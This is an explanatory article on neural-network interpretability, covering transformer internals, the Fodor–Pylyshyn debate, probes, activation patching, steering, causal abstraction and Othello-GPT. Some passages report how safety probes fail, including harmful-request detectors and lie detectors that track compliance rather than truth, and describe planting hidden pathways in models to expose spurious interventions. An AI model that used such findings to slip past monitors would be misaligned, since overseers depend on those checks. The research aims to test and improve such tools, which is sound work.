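# How neural networks store and retrieve structured knowledge, and whether non-symbolic representations can be detected

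## What does it mean for a network to store structured knowledge?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. During training, the network processes examples, and each number is adjusted to make the output slightly less wrong. Nobody writes facts or rules into the network by hand, but a network trained on enough text will complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and one trained on enough game records will propose legal moves in games that were not in its training data.

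Doing this reliably seems to take more than a collection of separate items. Knowledge is structured when its items are related, as a disc is to the square it sits on or a capital is to its country, and a change to one item has consequences for others. Researchers want to find out where a network stores this structure, what form it takes, and how the network retrieves it when a prediction depends on it.

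The form in which a model stores knowledge matters for AI safety. Inspecting a model's internals can reveal the knowledge stored there, including knowledge missing from its answers, but only if the inspector's tools can detect the form in which it is stored. If they can't, finding nothing is not evidence that the knowledge is absent.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which can be words, parts of words and punctuation marks in a text, or moves in a game record. The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and adds information about the token's position in the sequence.

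*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a transformer as running parallel streams, one for each token position. The running vector at a position is called its residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the result stays available to later layers unless another addition cancels it.

A layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention carries information between positions. At each position, an attention head scores that position and every earlier one for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds to the stream a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions. (In models that predict the next token, attention can't use later positions.) The MLP works on each position separately and consists of neurons, often thousands of them. Each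 neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through a function that lets large positive values through and reduces negative ones to roughly zero, multiplies its own fixed vector by the result, and adds that to the stream. One can think of a neuron as detecting a pattern in the stream and adding a particular vector in response.

If $x$ stands for the vector at one position, a layer does the following:

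$$x \leftarrow x + \text{attention}(x \text{ and the vectors at earlier positions})$$
$$x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(x)$$

After the last layer, the network converts $x$ into a score for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the network to reduce the mismatch.

### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the activations

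A network uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which include the numbers each neuron uses in its sum, and they then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network produces at a layer for one input, and they last only while the network processes that input.

A network has to store lasting knowledge in its weights, since nothing else persists from one input to the next. This includes facts, such as the capital of France, and rules, such as how discs flip in Othello. The network has to represent the current situation in its activations, for example that f5 holds a white disc after a particular sequence of moves.

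"Retrieval" means different things for weights and activations. A network retrieves a fact from its weights by processing a prompt until information stored in those fixed weights appears in the residual stream. It retrieves information from its activations when one component reads what another has already written. Millière and Buckner compare each residual stream to an addressable memory that attention heads write to and read from.

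Most predictions need both information from the prompt and knowledge stored in the weights. Take the prompt "Anna has moved from Paris to Oslo. The country she lives in now is". The network gets Anna's location from the prompt and has to carry it in activations. The fact that Oslo is in Norway isn't in the prompt, so it has to come from the weights. The distinction also limits what a finding can show. A researcher who finds the current state of a game board in a network's activations still has to find the rule that computed it.

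### Why researchers use games, and how Othello works

A board game gives researchers a complete and agreed list of what a network should keep track of, which nobody has for ordinary text. Rose (2005), a former world champion, explains in the manual *Othello* that a game transcript gives the order of the moves but not the discs that each move flipped, so the reader has to replay the game by the rules to get the position. A short program can replay any number of generated games in the same way and label all 64 squares after every move. Researchers can then compare the labels with the network's activations at the same move.

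Othello is a game for two players on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Columns run from a to h, left to right, and rows from 1 to 8, top to bottom. Black discs start on d5 and e4, white discs on d4 and e5, and Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, every move must outflank at least one opposing disc. A player outflanks discs by trapping them in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The player must flip all outflanked discs. A player who cannot outflank any disc loses the turn, and when neither side can move, the player with more discs showing wins.

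Rose's worked opening begins f5, f6, e6, f4. Black's f5 traps the white disc on e5 against d5 and turns it black. White's f6 traps the same disc diagonally against d4 and turns it back. Black's e6 traps it against e4, so it is black once more. White's f4 then works in two directions at once: it catches e4 between f4 and d4, and f5 between f4 and f6. In the nine squares concerned, the move has this effect:

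| Row | Columns d, e, f before White's f4 | Columns d, e, f after White's f4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | white, black, empty | white, white, white |
| 5 | black, black, black | black, black, white |
| 6 | empty, black, white | empty, black, white |

In the Othello opening f5 f6 e6 f4, the disc on e5 changes colour on each of the first three moves, although the move list never mentions e5. Black may now play g5, which traps the white disc on f5 between g5 and the black disc on e5. If f5 had stayed black, g5 would be illegal. A network that receives only these four moves and has to predict a legal fifth is given none of this information explicitly.

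Games are small, closed worlds with precise rules. We can therefore learn only a little from a network that keeps an orderly record of where the discs are on a board about how a language model stores looser knowledge, such as who distrusts whom in a novel.

### The dispute over symbols

Researchers debated whether neural networks could hold structure at all long before transformers. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the day, then known as connectionist models, could not explain human thought. They contrasted these networks with "Classical" systems, which work on symbols the way a conventional computer does. A Classical system builds complex representations out of simpler ones, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement. Its operations also respond to that arrangement, so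 it can use one rule to derive P from anything of the form "P and Q", however complicated P is. In a simple network, by contrast, one node might stand for "A and B" and another for "A", with the first exciting the second. The network makes the right inference, but the node for "A and B" does not contain the node for "A", even though its label contains the letter "A".

Their main evidence was systematicity, the fact that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Learning a language from a phrase book wouldn't guarantee this, because one can memorise any page and skip the rest. One would expect the two abilities to occur together if both thoughts consist of the same parts in different positions, but the pairing is unexplained if each thought is a single unstructured item.

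Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered giving networks features with the role built in, such as "John-agent" and "Mary-patient". This fails because "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has exactly the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would distinguish the two, but then the number of basic features approaches the number of sentences in the language. Apart from the spelling, "John-agent" is also no more related to "John-patient" than to any other feature, so systematicity remains unexplained.

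They conceded that a network could implement a Classical system, but held that the network would then be mere hardware as far as psychology was concerned. The concession matters much more to someone studying a trained network, because it turns the dispute into an empirical question about whether training produced such an implementation.

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, thought the critics had underrated vectors. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, he had shown how to give every role and every filler (whatever occupies the role) its own pattern of activity, combine each role's pattern with its filler's, and add all the pairs together in the same units. Provided no role pattern is a weighted sum of the others, a simple operation recovers each filler exactly. Fodor (1997) still rejected this solution almost a decade later in *Connectionism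 and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*. One complaint from the Classical side was that the parts of a summed vector might play no causal role and be visible only to the mathematician who extracts them, whereas in a Classical machine the parts themselves drive the computation. It is fair to demand that the parts have effects, and researchers can test this in a trained network by altering a supposed part and observing the output.

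Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that modern networks do well enough on the classic behavioural tests that passing them is no longer good evidence of symbols inside. Among other things, they want researchers to look at the mechanism. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), however, maintain in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that networks still fail to be systematic in the required sense.

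### Three contrasts that are easy to confuse

"Symbolic or non-symbolic" is a question about parts. A symbolic representation has discrete parts that keep their identity when they recombine in different roles.

Whether a code is local or distributed depends on how many units represent each item. An Othello board can illustrate Smolensky's distinctions. A purely local code has one unit for each possible content of each square. With 64 squares and three possible contents (black, white, empty), that makes 192 units, most of them inactive at any moment. A semi-local code gives each square its own pool of units and represents the square's content as a pattern over that pool. A fully distributed code represents the squares themselves as patterns too, and uses one shared set of units for the whole board.

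A distributed code can be symbolic even though no unit stands for any one thing. Suppose a network with two units represents who loves whom. Let John be the number 1, Mary 3 and Bill 5, and set the first unit to agent plus patient and the second to agent minus patient. "John loves Mary" is then (4, −2) and "Mary loves John" is (4, 2). Neither unit represents the agent or the patient by itself, so the code is fully distributed. It is also symbolic, because half the sum of the two units is always the agent, half the difference is always the patient, and John is 1 in either role. If Bill replaces Mary as the patient in "John loves Mary", the code becomes (6, −4). Both units have changed, but half their sum is still 1, which is John.

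A code can also be local without having discrete parts. An example is a single unit whose activation rises smoothly with the share of the board that is black. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the related point that spreading a representation over many units does not give it constituents.

A static code can be read from one snapshot of the activations, while a dynamic code stores information in how the activations change. Similarly, a single photograph of a pendulum shows its position but not its speed. In a transformer, the change could run from layer to layer or from token to token. This distinction is also independent of whether a code is symbolic, since Morse code unfolds in time and is symbolic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists dynamical systems theory separately from the Fodor and Pylyshyn debate, under anti-representationalism. That view goes further than anything at issue here,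 because a dynamic code still carries information.

### What would count as non-symbolic

A non-symbolic representation carries information but lacks discrete, separately reusable parts. This defines it only by what is missing, so testing for it requires positive signs, and three are worth looking for.

One is that the values vary continuously, so that in-between activations have in-between meanings and a small shift along some path in the activations produces a correspondingly small shift in what the network does. Real-valued activations are not enough, because activations are always real numbers. They are in the two-unit code above, yet an agent value of 2 there would stand for nobody. It is also not enough that some patterns lie closer together than others. Smolensky had offered such closeness as a mark of vectors as opposed to symbols, and Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that practically any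 theory of cognition implies some measure of distance between representations.

Another sign is that the parts cannot be changed independently. In a separable code for a board, some change to the activations switches f5 from white to black without affecting the other 63 squares. If every such change also affects other squares, the contents are entangled.

The remaining sign is that parts lose their identity in new roles. Suppose a researcher works out how a network represents John as the one who loves. If the researcher can't use this to predict anything about how the network represents John as the one who is loved, the network has something like separate "John-agent" and "John-patient" representations, with no representation of John common to both.

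A code can have some of these properties without the others. Role-specific features such as "John-agent" are discrete and can be switched on and off individually, but they fail the test of identity. Saying which properties a code has is therefore more informative than just calling it non-symbolic. A single method that cleanly separates the parts, and whose edits change the output as predicted, is good evidence that the parts exist. If a method fails to separate them, the parts may be missing or the method may be using the wrong coordinates. For example, inspecting the two units above one at a time would not reveal a representation of John.

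## How can one test what a network represents?

Researchers can test whether a network represents something, such as the colour of the disc on f5, in two basic ways. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to try to read the colour from the network's activations. Or they can make a causal intervention, which means changing the activations partway through a run and checking whether the output changes as it should if those activations represent the colour.

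### Training a probe

Suppose a network has learned to predict Othello moves. A researcher runs it on thousands of games and saves the activations at one layer after every move. The researcher then replays the games to label each saved vector with what was on square f5 at that point. Next, the researcher trains the probe on some of the games, without changing the network's weights, and measures how often the probe is right on the rest. The researcher needs to set aside whole games because neighbouring positions in one game share most of their discs.

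The usual linear probe is logistic regression. If we leave empty squares out for simplicity, it turns an activation vector $x$ into a probability that f5 is white:

$$p(\text{white} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one per unit, and $b$ is an offset. Training adjusts both to minimize the average of $-\log p(\text{correct label})$. With three possible contents, the probe has a set of weights for each and converts the three scores into probabilities that sum to one.

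Take a layer with only two units and four training positions. Suppose training stops at $w = (2, -2)$ and $b = 0$:

| Disc on f5 | Activation $(x_1, x_2)$ | $w \cdot x + b$ | Probe's probability of white |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | (3, 2) | 2 | 0.88 |
| white | (5, 4) | 2 | 0.88 |
| black | (2, 3) | −2 | 0.12 |
| black | (4, 5) | −2 | 0.12 |

The difference between the two units gives the colour, but neither unit gives it alone. For example, $x_1$ is 3 or 5 for white and 2 or 4 for black. If a new game produces (6, 4.5), the weighted sum is 3 and the probe gives white a probability of 0.95. The researcher can check this prediction against the replayed board.

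### Changing the activations

After the opening moves f5 f6 e6 f4, g5 is legal for Black only because f5 is white. If the network uses $x_1 - x_2$ as its record of the colour of f5, then changing that difference should change the score the network gives g5.

One way to do this is to add a vector to the activation. The average activation is (4, 3) for white and (3, 4) for black, so the vector from white to black is (−1, 1). Adding it to (3, 2) gives (2, 3), and the network continues its computation from this new activation. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output the legal moves for the same board with a black disc on f5 instead of a white one, and those moves don't include g5. In language models, researchers call this kind of addition steering.

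Activation patching tests what a network represents by replacing some of its activations in one run with activations from another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example in which a researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

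A researcher can also patch along a single direction. If $v$ is a vector of length one, the patched activation is

$$x_{\text{patched}} = x_{\text{target}} + (v \cdot x_{\text{source}} - v \cdot x_{\text{target}})\,v$$

In the Othello example, let the target be (3, 2), the source (4, 5) and $v = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Replacing the target's component along $v$ with the source's again gives (2, 3). Swapping the whole vector would give (4, 5), which also brings in whatever else the layer holds about the other game.

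An intervention can distinguish between networks for which a probe gives the same results. Suppose network A computes its score for g5 as $4(x_1 - x_2)$. The edit takes the score from 4 to −4, as predicted. Network B has the same two units and a third, $c$, which is 1 when f5 is white and −1 when it is black, and its score for g5 is $4c$. The same edit doesn't change $c$, so the score stays at 4. A probe on the first two units is equally accurate for both networks, but only network A uses those units to compute its score.

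### The information was there from the start

The list of moves in an Othello game determines the board, so any vector that encodes the list also determines the board, even if the network has only stored its input. A powerful enough probe, trained on enough games, could itself learn to compute the board from the moves, making it seem as if the network had computed it.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this argument precise. The mutual information between a property $T$ and a representation $R$ is the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$:

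$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Processing can lose information but can't create it, so a network's activations can't contain more information about a property $T$ of the input than the input does. They contain the same amount if different inputs always produce different activations, which is a mild assumption for vectors of real numbers. The activations of BERT, an early language model, therefore contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself.

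Many researchers prefer simple probes, reasoning that a simple probe can't learn the task by itself. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that one should instead use the best probe available, because a probe's errors give only a lower bound on the information present, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. This is right for measuring how much information is present. For Othello, though, we already know the amount, and it would be the same for an untrained network that kept its inputs distinct. The more interesting question is whether the network has turned the moves into a board that its later layers can use.

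Linear probes suit that question quite well. Neurons also start from a weighted sum, so a single neuron in the next layer could read anything that a linear probe reads. The drawback is that a linear probe can miss information in another form. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* is an example: *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports probes that predict from a model's activations whether it will answer correctly. For one reasoning model, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network 0.76. (AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

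### Controls for probes

One control is to train the same probe on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares trained networks with 100 randomised copies. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain and found apparent responses to human emotions, because they used a standard analysis without the proper correction. If $k$ of the $B$ randomised copies do at least as well as the trained network, the estimated probability of getting a result that good by chance is $(1 + k)/(B + 1)$.

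Some familiar results look much weaker under this test. Probes for whether a film review is positive beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the randomised copies at any layer. Another experiment used a small language model, Pythia-160m, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's initial token vectors already explained about 45% of the variation. Randomised layers reduced this to 38%, and the trained layers ended up clearly above that baseline. The model seems to build up its representation of space across layers, but much of what a probe finds is already in the initial token vectors.

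Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead kept the trained network and randomised the labels. They were probing ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and the word keeps that tag wherever it appears. A probe can learn this only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

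| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe learns nonsense labels almost as well as grammatical ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the probe to 10 hidden units barely lowers its accuracy on the grammar task and makes memorising harder. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help.

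Control tasks also have limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the probes took their input from an untrained network, so the control measures the representation as well as the probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) adds that random labels work for properties of single words, but it is less clear how to use them for whole sentences.

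Even a simple, selective probe can learn the wrong property. The best check is to test it on new data in which the property is separated from the features that usually occur with it. *False Sense of Security* (2025) describes a probe for harmful requests that scored 99.6% on data like its training set but 29.5% on another collection of harmful requests. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), most existing probes for truth had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94, but nearly all did worse than chance once the test separated truth from compliance. These below-chance scores suggest that the probes had been tracking compliance.

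*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests kept about the same accuracy on later versions of a model, even though further training rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees. But the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so the stable property they detect is only partly harmfulness.

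### Does the network use what the probe reads?

None of these controls would distinguish network A from network B. Belinkov points out that researchers train the probe separately from the network, so the probe's accuracy shows that the network's representations correlate with the property, but not whether the network uses the property to make its predictions.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this gap for a truth probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activations into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few items from a learned dictionary. They ranked the features twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to it. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing shared features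 flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe's direction evidently mixes features the model uses with features that only correlate with them.

Interventions are stronger evidence because they directly test whether the network uses a representation, and because a hypothesis can predict a specific new output that damage to the network would be unlikely to produce. Their effects can be inconsistent, though. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions about its behaviour and attitudes. For each set, they averaged the difference between activations for answers that did and did not show the behaviour, then added this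 average to the model's activations during new runs. The average effect was in the intended direction, but about a third of individual cases moved the other way, with the share ranging from 3% in some sets to 50% in others.

Steering worked better where the individual differences pointed in similar directions. The size of the average difference seems to matter less. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports no meaningful relationship between that size and the success of steering across 50 behaviours. In a later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun attributes the failures to representations that are often too non-linear for one direction to capture. That is plausible, but the differences could also be scattered because a set of questions mixes several behaviours.

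A failed intervention is weak evidence that the network lacks the information, because the network may have a backup. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two units copy the input and the output is on if either unit is on. Switching off one unit doesn't change the output, because the other is enough to produce it. Something similar may happen with the language in which a model writes. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding one direction reliably changes the output language, but removing that direction doesn't completely erase the language's identity.

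### Testing a whole algorithm

Hypotheses about networks usually involve several variables and how they depend on each other. For Othello, one might propose that the network computes the contents of the 64 squares from the moves played, then computes the legal moves from those contents. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such an algorithm is a correct simplified description of a network.

The researcher assigns each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network, with a rule for translating activations into values of the variable. The description is correct if it makes no difference whether one changes the network and translates the result, or makes the corresponding change in the algorithm. In symbols, with $L$ for the network, $H$ for the algorithm, $i$ for an intervention on the network, $\omega(i)$ for its counterpart in the algorithm and $\tau$ for the translation:

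$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) works through a small example. The algorithm takes four bits, checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and outputs 1 if both checks gave the same answer. In the matching network, two hidden units compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. These units have the same value only if the first two bits are equal, so together they can represent the first check. Another pair does the same for the last two bits.

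To test the match, one can run the network on 1100, where both checks succeed and the output should be 1. One then replaces the values of the first pair of hidden units with those from a run on 1000, where the first check fails. The algorithm now predicts an output of 0, so the network should also output 0. Repeating this for many pairs of inputs gives the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

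Real networks rarely assign separate neurons to each variable. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to variables spread over overlapping sets of neurons, and showed that patching, steering and several other methods fit into it. A common technique for finding such variables is distributed alignment search (DAS). It learns new coordinates for the activations, chosen so that swapping some of the coordinates changes the output as the algorithm predicts. In the two-unit example, good coordinates would be $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$, and swapping $x_1 - x_2$ would change only f5.

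A high score for one algorithm doesn't rule out another that scores equally well. How freely the coordinates can be chosen also matters, because unrestricted non-linear translations can make almost any algorithm fit.

### Right answer, wrong mechanism

An intervention can also succeed for reasons unrelated to how the network normally works. For example, a researcher studying network B, which ignores $x_1 - x_2$, might add the vector (−1, 1) five times if adding it once had no effect. This moves the activation from (3, 2) to (−2, 7). Suppose that in real games the two units never differ by more than 2, and that the network contains a neuron that computes $\max(0, x_2 - x_1 - 3)$ and subtracts the result from the score for g5. The neuron outputs 0 in every real game, but now it outputs 6, and the score falls from 4 to −2. The researcher sees the predicted result and wrongly concludes that the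 network normally uses $x_1 - x_2$.

Smaller edits can do this too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four units, where natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0) for one class and (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) for the other. A neuron computing $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$ outputs 0 for all four. Adding the average difference between the classes once to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The neuron then outputs 0.5, and this alone flips the decision.

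Averaged differences, sparse autoencoders and DAS have all been found to push activations away from their natural distribution in real models. This is often harmless because later layers ignore the change, but whether it is harmless depends on the claim the researcher wants to support.

Makelov and colleagues described a subtler problem with patching along a direction. Suppose that one unit tracks a property but does not affect the output, while a second unit can change the output but is always 0. Activations are (1, 0) when the property is present and (−1, 0) when it is absent. Patching along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from the first case into the second gives (0, 1). This turns on the second unit and changes the output, as if the researcher had found where the network stores the property. Replacing the activations of both units would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged, so comparing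 the two patches can expose the illusion. In a language model, they used DAS to find such a direction in a layer that contributes very little to the task.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, so the researchers could switch them off to see which of about 1.4 million interventions had depended on them. Checking whether the edited activations looked natural did not help distinguish these interventions from genuine successes. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than genuine successes did.

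Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen forced neurons in later layers back into the range they show in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This picked out the false successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway had pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.

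Methods that search for an effective intervention are especially vulnerable because they count any route to the right output as a success. When the planted pathways were of the more visible kind, 81% to 100% of DAS successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on them. In GPT-2 and Pythia models that nobody had tampered with, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The exception among untampered models was Qwen2.5-7B, at about 30% on a grammar task, but only when the researchers barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These rates leave out pathways that keep every neuron within its range, so the true rates could be higher.

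## Does a network trained only on Othello moves keep track of the board?

A network could predict legal Othello moves either by exploiting correlations in the game records, such as which squares players tend to fill soon after f5, or by working out where the discs are and which moves that position allows. In *Emergent world representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built a network to find out which method it would use.

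Their network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with eight layers, eight attention heads per layer and about 25 million weights. Each activation vector has 512 numbers. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (discs occupy the four central squares at the start). Each token begins as a random vector, so the input does not indicate that c4 is next to b4, that discs have colours or that there is a board.

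Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games, of which they had about 140,000. They then checked how often each network's top prediction was an illegal move in new games. The rate was 0.01% for the network trained on random games, 5.17% for the one trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. A later section covers the failures of the championship network. The Othello results below all concern networks trained on random games.

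Memorising games can't explain the 0.01% error rate. Othello has four possible first moves, and Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games that excluded one of those openings, and with it a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was only 0.02% on games the network had never seen. Some positions in those games can also arise from the other openings, but that only helps a network that can recognise a position from a list of moves.

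### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Guessing "empty" every time would be wrong for about 53% of squares. They used linear probes and also small neural networks with one hidden layer, and repeated everything on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. The error rates, in per cent, were:

| Probe | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
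|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | untrained | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Linear | trained | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Non-linear | untrained | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| Non-linear | trained | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained network than on the untrained one, and their error never fell below 20%. The non-linear probes' error fell to 1.7% on the trained network but was about 25% on the untrained one, so they can't have computed the board from the moves on their own. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

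One can reach an error rate of 20% without keeping track of flips. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated that a record of which player placed each disc is enough to predict 80% of squares correctly. The linear probe for black, white and empty was right for only 74% in Garg's analysis, so its score is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips.

### Editing the board

To find out whether Othello-GPT uses the board, Li and colleagues edited it. Suppose f5 holds a white disc and the researcher wants the network to continue as if the disc were black. The non-linear probe takes the activation vector and outputs a probability that f5 is black. Calculus gives the direction in which to change the 512 numbers so that this probability rises fastest. The researcher takes a small step in that direction and repeats the process until the probe reads "black". If $x$ is the activation, $B'$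 the desired board, $p(x)$ the probe's output and $\mathcal{L}$ the mismatch between the two, each step is

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the step size. Training a network works in much the same way, except that here the weights stay fixed and the activation changes.

A single edit to the network's activations may not last. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped a disc at the fifth layer, but the probe at the sixth layer showed the original colour again. This is probably because they edited only the activations at the latest move, while attention kept bringing in information from earlier moves. They therefore repeated the edit at each later layer. Starting at the fourth layer worked best. Earlier layers don't yet represent the board reliably, and starting too late leaves the network too few layers to compute moves from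 the new board.

They tested this on 1,000 positions, changing one square in each. If the edited board allowed $N$ legal moves, they took the network's top $N$ predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missing. Scored against the new board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each wrong move also displaces a right one and counts as two errors, so 0.12 errors is about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

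Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is probably the most persuasive of the early results, because an edit that produces an unreachable board can't have worked by making the network continue some other game from its training data.

Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn and measured how much the probability of a particular move fell. The squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. For g5 in the opening f5 f6 e6 f4, these would presumably be f5 and e5. When a move flips discs along two lines, editing one line makes little difference because the other still makes the move legal.

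### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) soon overturned the conclusion that the network represents the board non-linearly, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used the same trained network and the same kind of linear probe, and changed only the labels. Instead of labelling discs by colour, they labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The accuracy of the linear probes rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%, higher than non-linear probes had reached with colour labels.

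The disc on d5 stays black throughout the opening f5 f6 e6 f4, but its new label changes with every move. After f5 it is White's turn, so the disc is "yours". After f6 it is "mine", after e6 "yours" and after f4 "mine" again.

This difference is enough to defeat a linear probe. Let $m$ be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. If +1 stands for a black disc and −1 for a white one, the colour is the product of the two:

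| Player to move | Whose disc | $t$ | $m$ | Colour $= m \times t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | yours | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | mine | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose the activations contain $m$ and $t$ as two separate numbers. A linear probe computes $w_1 m + w_2 t + b$ and should give a positive score for black and a negative one for white. For the two black rows, this requires $w_1 + w_2 + b > 0$ and $-w_1 - w_2 + b > 0$. Adding these gives $b > 0$. For the two white rows, it requires $-w_1 + w_2 + b < 0$ and $w_1 - w_2 + b < 0$, and adding these gives $b < 0$. No values of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ satisfy all four conditions, even though the activations contain both numbers needed to determine the color.

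A non-linear probe needs only two hidden neurons to get the colour, because for these values

$$m \times t = \max(0, m + t) + \max(0, -m - t) - 1$$

The non-linear probes of Li and colleagues therefore probably extracted two features, whether a disc belonged to the player to move and whose turn it was, and multiplied them to get the disc's colour.

The scores are consistent with this explanation. On average over a whole game, about 47% of squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square but did no better than chance on the colour of discs would be right for $47 + 53/2 = 73.5\%$ of squares. The linear colour probes of Nanda and colleagues were right for about 75%, and the one in Garg's analysis for 74%. With the new labels, the linear probe in Garg's analysis reached 99%, far above the 81% possible without simulating flips.

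The same arithmetic may also explain why edits based on linear probes did worse than no edit, as Li and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper. In the table, $(m, t)$ averages (0, 0) over the two black rows and also over the two white rows, so there is no single direction from white to black for an edit to follow.

There is a direction from "yours" to "mine", however. Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient method with a single addition at each layer:

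$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, d$$

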